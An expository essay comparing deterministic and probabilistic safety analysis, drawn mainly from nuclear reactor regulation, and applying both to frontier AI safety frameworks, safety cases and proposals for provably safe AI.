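# Deterministic and probabilistic approaches to the safety of frontier AI

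## How engineers decide that a dangerous system is safe enough

Engineers use two main methods, deterministic and probabilistic safety analysis, to decide whether a dangerous system is safe enough to build and run. In deterministic analysis, they show that the system can withstand a fixed list of severe accidents with a safety margin. In probabilistic analysis, they estimate how likely each accident is and how much harm it would do, then compare the total risk with a limit. Nuclear engineers have developed both methods in the most detail. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published policies for making the same kind of decision about their own products, which has again raised the choice between the two methods.

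"Safe enough" is deliberately a weaker claim than "safe". To license a reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", a legal standard that the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) quotes. The NRC adds that this does not mean eliminating all risk, so an applicant does not have to prove that no accident can happen. An AI company has to make a similar judgement before it releases a model, but its own managers and board usually make that judgement.

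### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. A hazard is a source of danger, such as a reservoir above a town or a reactor full of radioactive fuel. Harm is the damage that occurs if the danger is realized. Risk combines that damage with its likelihood. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of an ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small aboard the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the liner is a safeguard. More safeguards make the risk smaller, but on Kaplan and Garrick's account they never bring it to zero.

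A risk analysis, as they defined it, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would the consequences be? The analyst draws up a list of scenarios. Each line holds a description of the scenario (s), its probability (p) and a measure of the damage (x), and the risk is the whole list:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Many people would rather have a single number, and get one by multiplying probability by consequence. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading. Suppose one plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills a thousand people, and another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills one. Both average one death in a thousand years, and hardly anyone living nearby would call them equivalent. So analysts keep the two quantities separate. They sort the scenarios by damage, add up the probabilities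 starting from the worst, and draw a curve that gives, for any level of damage, the chance of at least that much. (The Reactor Safety Study, an American study of nuclear accidents from 1975, made such curves well known.)

"How likely" can refer to a frequency, which can in principle be counted, such as how often a certain make of pump fails to start in a thousand attempts. If an accident has never happened, there is nothing to count, and for such cases Kaplan and Garrick used "probability" to mean a degree of belief. They calibrated it with a lottery, so that giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Even precise-looking figures for rare catastrophes nearly always rest partly on such beliefs.

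Kaplan and Garrick formally defined a hazard as a list of scenarios and their consequences, without probabilities. A deterministic analyst works with more or less the same list. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment in Regulation*, the agency traditionally asked what could go wrong and with what consequences, and only later asked how likely it was. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) glossary makes the same distinction between a "consequence assessment", which leaves probabilities out, and a "risk assessment", which normally includes them.

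### The parts of a reactor

Most of the worked examples in this field come from nuclear reactors. A reactor's core holds the fuel, which produces the heat. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type in the United States, the core contains 150 to 200 fuel assemblies, according to the NRC's *Pressurized Water Reactors*. Electric pumps drive the coolant, which is water under pressure, past the fuel. The water carries the heat to a steam generator, and the steam turns a turbine. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so a core that loses its coolant can still overheat and melt.

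If a pipe breaks and the coolant pours out, several emergency pumps start automatically and refill the reactor vessel from a large outdoor tank. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Safety Issues with Pressurized Water Reactors* (2008) puts the tank's supply at 30 to 45 minutes. After that, the pumps recirculate the spilled water that has collected in the basement. This system needs electricity, which on-site diesel generators can supply if the grid fails. The reactor sits inside the containment, a building with concrete and steel walls three to five feet thick, which should hold in the radioactive material if the cooling fails. Engineers call this layering of independent protections defence in depth.

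### The two approaches

A parachute jump can illustrate the difference between the deterministic and probabilistic methods. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* explains its diagrams with the example of a jumper who carries a main parachute and a reserve.

In a deterministic safety analysis, the analyst assumes that a failure has already happened and calculates whether the remaining protection is enough. For a parachute system, the analyst might assume that the main parachute has failed, with the heaviest permitted jumper at the lowest permitted height, and calculate whether the reserve alone keeps the landing speed below a fixed limit. That limit is the acceptance criterion. If the result meets it, the equipment passes, and nobody has to estimate how often main parachutes fail. For a reactor, the analyst might assume that the largest coolant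 pipe breaks completely, and show that emergency cooling keeps the fuel below a maximum temperature. The accidents on the official list for this analysis are called the plant's design-basis accidents. Likelihood still plays a part, since somebody judged a broken pipe credible enough to go on the list. The NRC glossary describes this element of probability as implied but unquantified.

In a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the analyst traces every possible sequence of events. A parachute jump has three: the main parachute opens, the main fails and the reserve opens, or both fail and the jumper dies. The analyst then looks for ways the reserve could fail, such as tangled lines, a broken rip cord or a dead battery in the automatic release, and estimates the probability of each. Suppose the main parachute fails once in a thousand jumps, and the reserve fails once in every thousand times it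 is needed. Both then fail once in a million jumps, and the analyst compares that figure with a risk threshold, a stated maximum for the likelihood of harm of a given severity. Multiplying the two rates is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same careless person packed both parachutes, the true risk is higher, and much of the work in a PRA is finding such links between failures.

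The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same equipment. If the list of accidents contains only the failure of the main parachute, the deterministic analysis does not cover a jump in which both parachutes fail, but the PRA does. A jump with no reserve at all might pass a PRA, provided the main parachute was reliable enough to meet the threshold. It would always fail a rule that the jumper must survive the loss of the main parachute.

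### Frontier models, safety frameworks and safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) follows a British government definition of a frontier model as a system that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that matches or exceeds the most advanced systems in existence. Developers train such a model on data, whereas engineers assemble a reactor from parts they have designed. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers therefore have no complete blueprint of how a model works inside.

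A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from frontier AI models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. They differ considerably in detail, but most take the same general approach. OpenAI's treatment of biological weapons is an example.

The company begins with a threat model, a plausible path from the model to a catastrophe. Here, a person with only basic scientific training uses the model to make a known biological weapon. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes an ability that calls for stronger protection once a model has it. In the version that METR compared, a model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could give such novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat,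 compared with the tools available in 2021. In the evaluation, testers check whether the model has the ability. One method is an uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps novices with a task. Testers must also try to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation, because a less thorough test may miss abilities that a determined user would find.

If the model crosses the threshold, the company applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since anyone who steals them can run a copy. Others restrict what users can get the deployed model to do. The company then decides whether to proceed. OpenAI committed not to deploy a model at the "High" level until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. For the higher "Critical" level, it also required safeguards during development. Only nine of the twelve policies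 contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. The policies also change often. METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* has since listed version 3.1.

A capability test measures an aspect of hazard rather than risk. Touzet and colleagues insist that a model's capabilities are sources of risk, and that a test score does not show who would misuse the model, how often, or with what result.

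A safety case covers one system, whereas a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. Buhl and colleagues define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a given operational context. It has a scope (the conditions under which the argument holds), objectives (what "safe enough" means here), arguments that the system meets the objectives, and evidence for those arguments. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own framework and also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable, for instance why a model below a given capability threshold is safe to release.

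Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account could use. Its probabilistic objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. To support this, they list dangerous capabilities and set out to show, with test results and reports from outside experts, that the model has none of them, allowing for a year of improvements in how people use it. They never turn the test results into a probability. The sketch is only an illustration, but AI safety documents often have the same gap between a numerical objective and a non-numerical argument.

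Frameworks began as voluntary policies. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies each agreed to publish one. Governments have since written them into law. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws that cover safety frameworks (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A code of practice under the EU's AI Act commits its signatories to define risk tiers by model capabilities and allows them to add estimates of risk.

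The Californian law leaves most of the content to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement: developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Recommendations announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, but they are not yet law.

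### Three positions

People hold three main positions on how to set such standards. Some prefer the deterministic method, with a fixed list, pessimistic assumptions and firm limits, because it doesn't require them to trust a calculated probability for something that has never happened. Others prefer the probabilistic method, arguing that every list leaves something out and that nobody can tell which safeguards deserve the most effort without knowing the likelihoods. A third group would keep the fixed requirements and use risk estimates to check and adjust them. Touzet and colleagues found some mixture of the two methods in all five fields they surveyed (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) and recommended the same for AI.

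Much of the disagreement is about what people can know. A fixed list protects well only if the people who wrote it foresaw the accidents that matter. That is difficult for a machine with one purpose and perhaps too much to expect for a general-purpose model. A risk estimate is only as good as the evidence behind its probabilities, and there is little such evidence for catastrophes. The positions also differ on whether a tester should assume the worst or make the most realistic estimate and add an allowance for error. They differ, too, on how well a system should protect the public against events more severe than its designers planned for, and on whether the law should specify the safeguards or only the result they must achieve.

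## The deterministic view: withstand a fixed list of accidents

American regulators took up the deterministic method in the 1950s, when they had to license reactors with hardly any operating history. A 1957 study for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975, estimated that 3,400 people could die if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. Nobody knew how likely such an accident was. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that the AEC relied on a poll of experts for a figure of around one in a million per reactor per year, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number.

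People who hold the deterministic view think an engineer can manage without that number. They would have the engineer choose an accident at least as bad as any that could plausibly happen, and design the plant so that this accident would not seriously harm its neighbours. If the plant meets that standard, it matters much less whether the accident happens once in ten thousand years or once in ten million.

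### From the maximum credible accident to the design basis

In the 1950s, a company that wanted to build a reactor sent the AEC a report on the reactor's "maximum credible accident". *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) defined this as an accident whose hazard no other credible accident in the plant's lifetime would exceed. For a water-cooled reactor, it was usually the complete rupture of a major coolant pipe, after which the fuel melted and released part of its radioactive material into the reactor building. The companies' estimates of the damage varied widely. A 1959 AEC report attributed this partly to differences between plants but more to differences in engineering judgement (quoted in Parillo, 2019, *10 CFR 2.802 Petition for rulemaking Accident Dose Criteria*).

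The AEC responded in 1962 with a rule on where reactors could stand, and DiNunno and colleagues supplied a standard calculation to go with it. The analyst assumes that the fuel releases all its noble gases, half its halogens (the chemical group that includes iodine) and 1 per cent of its solids into the building, and that the building leaks 0.1 per cent of its contents a day. A person who stands at the edge of the site for the first two hours must receive a whole-body radiation dose of no more than 25 rem, and this limit sets a minimum distance between the reactor and its neighbours. Sprays and filters might have cut the airborne iodine by a further factor of 10 to 1,000, but the calculation leaves them out. DiNunno and colleagues conceded that the assumptions relied heavily on judgement and that the results were sometimes poor approximations, but they believed that the errors were on the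 safe side.

This scheme depended on the building staying intact. In 1966, reviewers of two large new plants realised that a molten core might burn through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment. The AEC's advisers concluded that a containment that could survive a meltdown would be very difficult to design, so the AEC concentrated on preventing meltdowns, with sounder pipes and stronger emergency cooling. The General Design Criteria, its basic engineering rules for reactors, changed accordingly. The 1965 draft required the containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. Under the final 1971 version, designers had to allow only for "degradation, but not total failure" of the cooling, according to the NRC's *Reactor Safety Course (R-800)*.

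Meanwhile the single maximum accident grew into a list. Reviewers first considered tornadoes for a plant in Arkansas, hurricanes for one in Florida and earthquakes for several in California, and then raised the same questions about plants elsewhere. After tornadoes cut all five power lines to the Dresden 1 reactor in Illinois, which had no emergency AC power of its own, on-site diesel generators became standard. The list became today's set of design-basis accidents. The NRC's *No Undue Risk* defines a beyond-design-basis accident as one that is possible but that designers did not fully allow for because they judged it too unlikely.

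### A toy plant and the largest pipe break

An imaginary plant can show how the analysis works. It has one reactor and two emergency cooling trains, A and B. A train is a complete set of equipment for one job, here a pump, its pipes and valves, and a diesel generator to power the pump if the grid fails. Either train alone can cool the core after any pipe break.

The analyst first chooses the initiating event. For a real licence, the NRC asks applicants to consider eight groups of possible events and sort the events by rough frequency. Some are expected several times in a plant's life and some perhaps once. Others, called limiting faults, are not expected to happen, but the applicant must consider them because they could release so much radioactive material. The applicant then analyses the worst cases in detail, so that the results bound the rest. For the toy plant, the analyst chooses the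 most violent loss of coolant, in which the largest pipe breaks clean through and water pours out of both ends.

The analyst then makes pessimistic assumptions about everything else, such as that the grid fails at the same moment as the pipe and that the fuel gives off 20 per cent more heat after shutdown than the best estimate. To calculate the dose outside the fence, the analyst assumes that the weather is worse than the site has about 95 per cent of the time and that a quarter of the core's iodine is free to leak out. That much iodine could escape only if the emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted, so the dose calculation is based on a failure that the cooling calculation has to rule out. Regulators accept this inconsistency because it makes the calculated dose higher.

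The analyst then adds the most damaging single equipment failure. The regulations define a single failure as an event that leaves a component unable to do its safety job, even if the same event disables several components. In real plants, the most damaging failure is usually a diesel generator that fails to start. In the toy plant, generator A fails, so pump A has no power and only train B is left.

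Finally, the analyst calculates how hot the fuel gets with only train B running and compares the result with the acceptance criterion, a maximum temperature for the metal tubes that hold the fuel. One train supplies enough water, so the temperature stays below the limit and the plant passes. It would also pass if train B failed instead. If each train could supply only half the necessary water, the plant would not pass, and the designer would have to enlarge the trains or add a third.

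Nine of the 55 General Design Criteria contain this single-failure rule, according to the NRC's *Some Observations On Risk-Informing Appendices A & B*. Under the rule, the NRC requires duplicate equipment for systems such as emergency cooling and presumes that they will be reliable as a result, instead of setting a limit on how often they may fail.

In the NRC's examples, the pessimistic assumptions together make the official dose from a large pipe break more than a hundred times the realistic one. Even so, the NRC does not rule out a dose above the limit. An accident that the list leaves out could cause one, such as a rupture of the reactor vessel itself or the loss of all AC power.

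### Layers of defence

Advocates of the deterministic method have never relied on the list alone. They also want defence in depth, so that the public is still protected if they are wrong about one barrier. The name comes from the First World War, when the French and German armies replaced a single front line with a deep system of trenches and strong points (NRC, *Defense in Depth*). *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports that engineers have not always used the term consistently. The usual modern scheme has five levels and comes from the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996).

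| Level | Aim | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent departures from normal operation | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Detect and control departures | Control and surveillance systems |
| 3 | Control accidents within the design basis | Emergency safety systems and procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their effects | Extra equipment and accident management |
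| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release | Emergency response outside the plant |

The toy plant's two cooling trains both belong to level 3. Duplicating equipment within a level is different from adding another level. In the 1960s, General Electric proposed making emergency cooling so reliable that the AEC could relax its containment requirements. Clifford Beck, an adviser at the AEC, replied that the company had missed the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". If the theory of how water cools a damaged core is wrong, a strong containment building might still help, but a second pump would not.

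### Aircraft, submarines and bridges

The oldest deterministic rule is probably the safety factor. An engineer works out the heaviest load a beam should ever carry and makes the beam strong enough for some multiple of it. With a factor of two, a beam that should never carry more than ten tonnes must be able to hold twenty.

Aircraft designers follow a rule similar to the single-failure rule. They must show that an airliner can still climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. As Touzet and colleagues point out, this requirement applies however improbable the failure is, so an engine maker cannot avoid it by proving that its engines almost never fail.

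The US Navy set up its SUBSAFE programme in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. The programme aims to give "maximum reasonable assurance" that a submarine's hull will stay watertight and that the boat can recover from flooding. Inspectors certify a boat only on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, meaning statements of fact that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test. Examples include the results of a hull test at a given pressure and records that trace a piece of metal back to its source. Nobody can verify a probabilistic risk assessment in this way, so the Navy does not certify submarines on the basis of one.

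In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the Scorpion in 1968, which had no SUBSAFE certificate. Training, maintenance and inspection must share the credit for this improvement with the rule about evidence. The programme also covers only flooding, not everything else that can go wrong on a submarine. Touzet and colleagues report that submarine engineers use probability estimates for new technology with no record of verified evidence, such as lithium-ion batteries. An AI developer who wanted to copy SUBSAFE would lack such a record most of the time, and would need such estimates too.

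### The argument from unknown errors

In the 1960s, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, gave three reasons not to base reactor design on calculated odds. Analysts could not be sure that they had thought of every way a plant could fail, or that their models matched how a severe accident would unfold, and they had too little data on how often parts failed. A dispute at the end of the decade supported him. General Electric, which sold the reactors, put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called that figure "nonsense". Experts in three countries put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000, which is at least 40 billion times higher.

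The philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson argue more generally in *Principles of engineering safety* (2008) that a safety factor protects a structure against heavier loads than expected, weaker material than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown kinds of failure, and human error in the design. Engineers can measure loads and materials and give them probabilities, but they have no good way of doing so for the other three. A design that aims only at a calculated probability of failure therefore covers only the dangers someone has quantified, whereas spare strength also gives some protection against the rest.

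Suppose an engineer calculates that a bridge has a one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing in a given year, but there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the calculation rests on a bad mistake. Nearly all the danger then comes from the possible mistake. Lowering the calculated chance to one in ten billion would barely make the bridge safer, while a thicker beam might keep it standing even if the engineer was wrong.

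The probability of a deliberate attack may also be impossible to estimate, because the attacker chooses the time and method. The NRC's policy on safety goals makes an exception for sabotage and the theft of nuclear material, leaving them under deterministic requirements because there is "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk" (quoted in Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021, *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors*). People who misuse an AI model also choose their time and method, so this exception is a closer precedent for AI than most failures of pumps and pipes.

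### Arbitrary margins and hidden dangers

Critics reply that someone still has to choose the size of the margin, often without a good reason. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, complained in 1967 that regulation by design-basis accidents was arbitrary. One example is the 1962 rule's dose limit of 300 rem for the thyroid. Parillo, an NRC engineer, calls that figure "somewhat arbitrary" and says the radiation standards of the time would have implied a limit of 150.

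An arbitrary limit does little harm if it is strict enough, unless it directs effort to the wrong place. Parillo's main objection is that control-room operators may receive no more than 5 rem over a 30-day accident, while the limit for a member of the public is 25 rem in two hours. Many plants only just meet the control-room limit, so their engineers have more reason to work on protecting operators than on protecting the public. The earthquake rules caused a similar problem. They required plants to keep running through a moderate earthquake and to shut down safely in a severe one, and set the moderate one at half the strength of the severe one. For some piping, the moderate earthquake determined the design. The NRC changed the rule in 1996.

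The list can also draw attention away from less dramatic accidents. General Electric argued in the 1960s that the AEC's design-basis events overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 proved the company right. Extra pump capacity doesn't help if operators misread a small leak and turn the pumps down. Möller and Hansson's argument therefore needs a qualification, because a margin protects against unknown errors only if they strain the part of the system that has the margin.

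Deterministic analysis also makes this hard to see, because it shows only whether a plant meets every criterion. Of two plants that do, one could be a hundred times more dangerous than the other. The General Design Criteria, in the copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, still describe their own development as "not yet complete". One of the open questions is how to handle faults that disable duplicate equipment, such as the toy plant's two generators, at the same time. That question has been open for fifty-five years, which suggests that the deterministic method has no easy answer to it.

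### Guarantees for AI

Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms AI might cause are so severe that their probability "*must* be zero", and that regulators should require deterministic safety proofs against them.

None of the older industries goes that far. A reactor that passes its analysis can still melt down in an accident outside the list. An airliner must survive losing one engine, but not all of them, and the Navy promises only "reasonable" assurance. A more modest version of the claim would fit these precedents better. For a few extreme harms, a developer would have to show that particular safeguards hold under stated worst-case conditions, and could not offer a low risk estimate instead.

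Touzet and colleagues argue that even the modest version is out of reach for current models. The accidents are hard to list in advance, and developers have no blueprint of a trained model, so they cannot test its parts one by one or predict its behaviour the way engineers use physics to predict the temperature of a reactor core. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for urgent investment in provably safe AI, meaning systems built to allow a mathematical proof that they stay within certain limits.

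The best-known proposal is "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification states formally what must never happen, and a verifier checks that the system obeys the specification in every situation the world model allows. If an AI system controlled the pumps in the toy plant, the world model would be a set of equations relating water flow to fuel temperature, and the specification would be the temperature limit. The verifier would have to prove that the AI would never give a command that broke the limit, whatever state the plant was in. This proof would cover every situation in the model, whereas a traditional analysis covers a list of accidents.

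Researchers have produced proofs of this kind for small systems. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of 45 neural networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and took in five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft. One proof showed that if the other aircraft was far away and much slower, the network's score for one piece of advice would always stay within a fixed bound. Later tools can handle larger networks, but a frontier model has billions of parameters or more and accepts almost any text. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify the safety of such models with the certainty a deterministic regime needs.

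Even with better tools, it would still be hard to specify what to prove. A limit on fuel temperature is easy to write as mathematics, but it is much harder to formalize the requirement that a model never give real help to someone who is making a biological weapon, because whether an answer helps depends on what the person already knows and does next. The proof would also be only as good as the world model it relies on, which here would have to include people.

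Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, raise a related objection from their experience with safety-critical software. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find that guaranteed safe AI addresses three of them. It leaves out analyzing the hazards, checking that the safety requirements address them, and making the overall argument that the system is safe, which they consider the hardest steps and the most likely to go wrong. They report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its specification, and that the problems have been in the requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, nobody had properly addressed the danger that a single faulty sensor could make the flight-control software act on false readings. Proving that the software met its specification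 would not have removed that danger.

Bloomfield and Rushby see more promise in guards, which are simple protective systems outside the main one. A reactor's protection system needs only a few measurements, such as pressure, temperature and flow, to detect whether the core is within safe bounds, and engineers can check the system thoroughly without a detailed model of the core. An AI system that ran the toy plant's pumps could have such a guard today, since the safe temperature range is known. Nobody has yet found a few measurements that would show whether a model that converses with the public is within safe bounds. Touzet and colleagues also warn that a capable model may get around even a well-defined boundary.

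## The probabilistic view: estimate how likely every accident is

Suppose a plant already meets every deterministic criterion, and its owner can afford a third cooling pump or better training for the operators, but not both. Supporters of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) think such choices determine how safe a plant is, and that nobody can make them well without estimating how often each accident would happen.

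Some of the best evidence for the probabilistic view comes from the power units that drove the space shuttle's hydraulics. Engineers had used a traditional method, working out how each part could fail and what would follow. They found 313 hazardous scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) reports that when analysts estimated the probabilities, 20 scenarios made up 99 per cent of the chance of losing the crew or the vehicle. The critical list included only 18 of those 20, and work on its other 88 items could have removed at most 1 per cent of the estimated risk.

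Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later became an NRC commissioner, considers "deterministic" a misnomer because the choice of design-basis accidents rests on unstated judgements of probability. He would rather state those judgements as numbers, with their uncertainties, so that independent experts can check them.

### Event trees and fault trees

Nobody can directly estimate how often a reactor core will melt, so analysts split the question into smaller ones that they have at least some data on, such as how often a pump fails to start.

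An event tree runs forwards in time. The analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and considers the safety systems in the order the plant needs them. The tree forks at each question, such as whether train A starts and, if it doesn't, whether train B does. Every path ends with the core either cooled or damaged. The analyst calculates a path's frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path.

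A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes and supplies the probabilities for the forks. The analyst writes "train A fails" at the top and joins the possible causes beneath it with logical gates. Under an "or" gate, any one cause is enough, so the probabilities of rare causes roughly add up. Under an "and" gate, all the causes must occur together, so the probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. Suppose that in the toy plant, train A's power supply fails 6 times in every 1,000 times it is needed, its pump 3 times and its valve once. Any of these failures stops the train, so the train fails about 10 times in 1,000, or 1 time in 100.

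Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, thought that the tree for a real plant might have billions of possible paths, from which analysts must pick out the few that matter. The method also handles intermediate states poorly. A valve can leak instead of being open or shut, and a fire can be anything from a smouldering cable to a blaze.

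### The toy plant and the small leak

The deterministic analysis of the toy plant looked only at a complete break of the largest pipe. Suppose such a break happens once in 10,000 years, while a small leak happens once in 100 years. Either cooling train can deal with either event, and each train fails 1 time in 100. If the trains fail independently, the frequency of core damage from a large break is:

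1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 100 million per year

Real trains are rarely so independent. The same mechanic may have serviced both diesel generators badly, or one flood may reach both pumps. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose a tenth of each train's failures have a cause that also disables the other train. Both trains then fail together 1 time in 1,000 from shared causes and about 1 time in 12,000 by coincidence (0.009 × 0.009), so the plant loses all its emergency cooling about eleven times as often as it would if the trains were independent.

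| Initiating event | Frequency | Core damage per year, independent failures | Core damage per year, a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large break | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 9 million |
| Small leak | Once in 100 years | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 90,000 |

The small leak now accounts for 99 per cent of the danger because it happens a hundred times as often as the worst break, and so is a hundred times as likely to coincide with the loss of both trains. The deterministic analysis correctly showed that one train can cool the core after the worst break, but a list of the worst accidents can omit the most likely route to disaster.

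The calculation also helps the owner decide what to buy. If the shared causes would also disable a third train, adding one would make a total loss of cooling only about 7 per cent less likely. Halving the likelihood of the shared causes, perhaps by buying generators from different makers and housing them in separate buildings, would reduce the likelihood of a total loss by almost half. Neither change would alter the result of the deterministic analysis, because the plant already passes.

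### From core damage to public harm

Nuclear analysts divide a full PRA into three levels. Level 1 ends with the core damage frequency, which for the toy plant is about 1 in 90,000 per year. At Level 2, the analyst works out whether the containment holds and how much radioactive material escapes. Level 3 covers where the wind carries the material, how many people it reaches and how many of them fall ill or die.

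A melted core does not always lead to a public disaster. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full PRA of nuclear power plants, predicted that the molten fuel would eventually melt through the concrete floor, but that the soil underneath would trap nearly all the material that was not gas. If the toy plant's containment failed early in one out of ten core melts, a large early release would happen about once in 900,000 years.

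The uncertainty grows from level to level. To predict deaths, the analyst needs to know the dose that would kill half the people who receive it. The Reactor Safety Study used 510 rads for patients with good supportive care. Lewis and colleagues found that experts' values ranged from about 400 to 600, enough to double or halve the predicted deaths. With only minimal care, deaths would roughly triple. Evacuation can matter even more. Smith and colleagues point out that if everyone leaves in time, the calculated radiation harm to the public falls to zero, even if people cannot go home for years.

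### Farmer's curve and the Reactor Safety Study

The first attempts to calculate the odds of a reactor disaster failed. In 1953, the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, which made plutonium for weapons, proposed examining each link in the chain of small failures that leads to a disaster, then combining the results. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), the company realised within eight months that it could not produce realistic figures. Its engineers struggled to imagine all the paths to failure and didn't know the statistics, while its statisticians didn't know the reactors. Fault trees, which came from aerospace work such as the Minuteman missile programme, later gave the two groups a common method.

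In 1967, F. R. Farmer, the British critic of design-basis accidents, proposed a standard for judging the results. He plotted the frequency of radioactive iodine releases against their size and drew a line separating tolerable accidents from intolerable ones. According to Griesmeyer and Okrent's *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, the line had a slope of -1.5 on logarithmic scales, so a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. This made the standard stricter for large accidents than one based only on expected deaths. Later British papers relaxed the slope, so that a release ten times as large only had to be ten times as rare.

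The line applies to one accident at a time, so a plant could still be dangerous if it had hundreds of possible accidents just below the line. Farmer knew this, according to Smith and colleagues, but he expected a few accidents to dominate the total.

The AEC began the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, in 1972. That March, Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had called General Electric's odds "nonsense", discussed the plan with Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor who would direct it. Wellock describes Hanauer as persuaded but troubled. The study took three years and involved about 60 people. They studied two plants in detail and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected the country to have by about 1980.

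Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Apostolakis says this was much more often than nuclear experts had assumed. The team also found that many meltdowns would not be catastrophes, whereas the experts had assumed that all of them would be. The executive summary put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, counting only deaths soon after the accident. It gave the uncertainty in the accident probabilities as a factor of five in either direction.

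### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

The AEC had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, according to the NRC's historian in *The Reactor Safety Study* (NRC, 2011). Critics attacked the study so strongly that in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group reported in September 1978 that the method was "sound" and that the NRC should use it more. It could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but was certain that the stated margins of error were much too narrow.

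Their most striking example was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If the rods failed independently, all three would fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred affected all three, they would fail together once in a million times. Rasmussen's team knew that the true probability lay between these two figures, so they multiplied them and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given a result hundreds of times higher.

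They also compared the study's figures with a real failure. During a test in Germany, operators of an American-designed reactor had found its emergency shutdown system out of order. From that one case in 659 reactor-years, Lewis and colleagues derived a failure rate of about 6 in 100,000 demands, four to five times the study's estimate. The study's estimate was fairly close for such a rare event, and far closer than the General Electric figure that Hanauer had dismissed.

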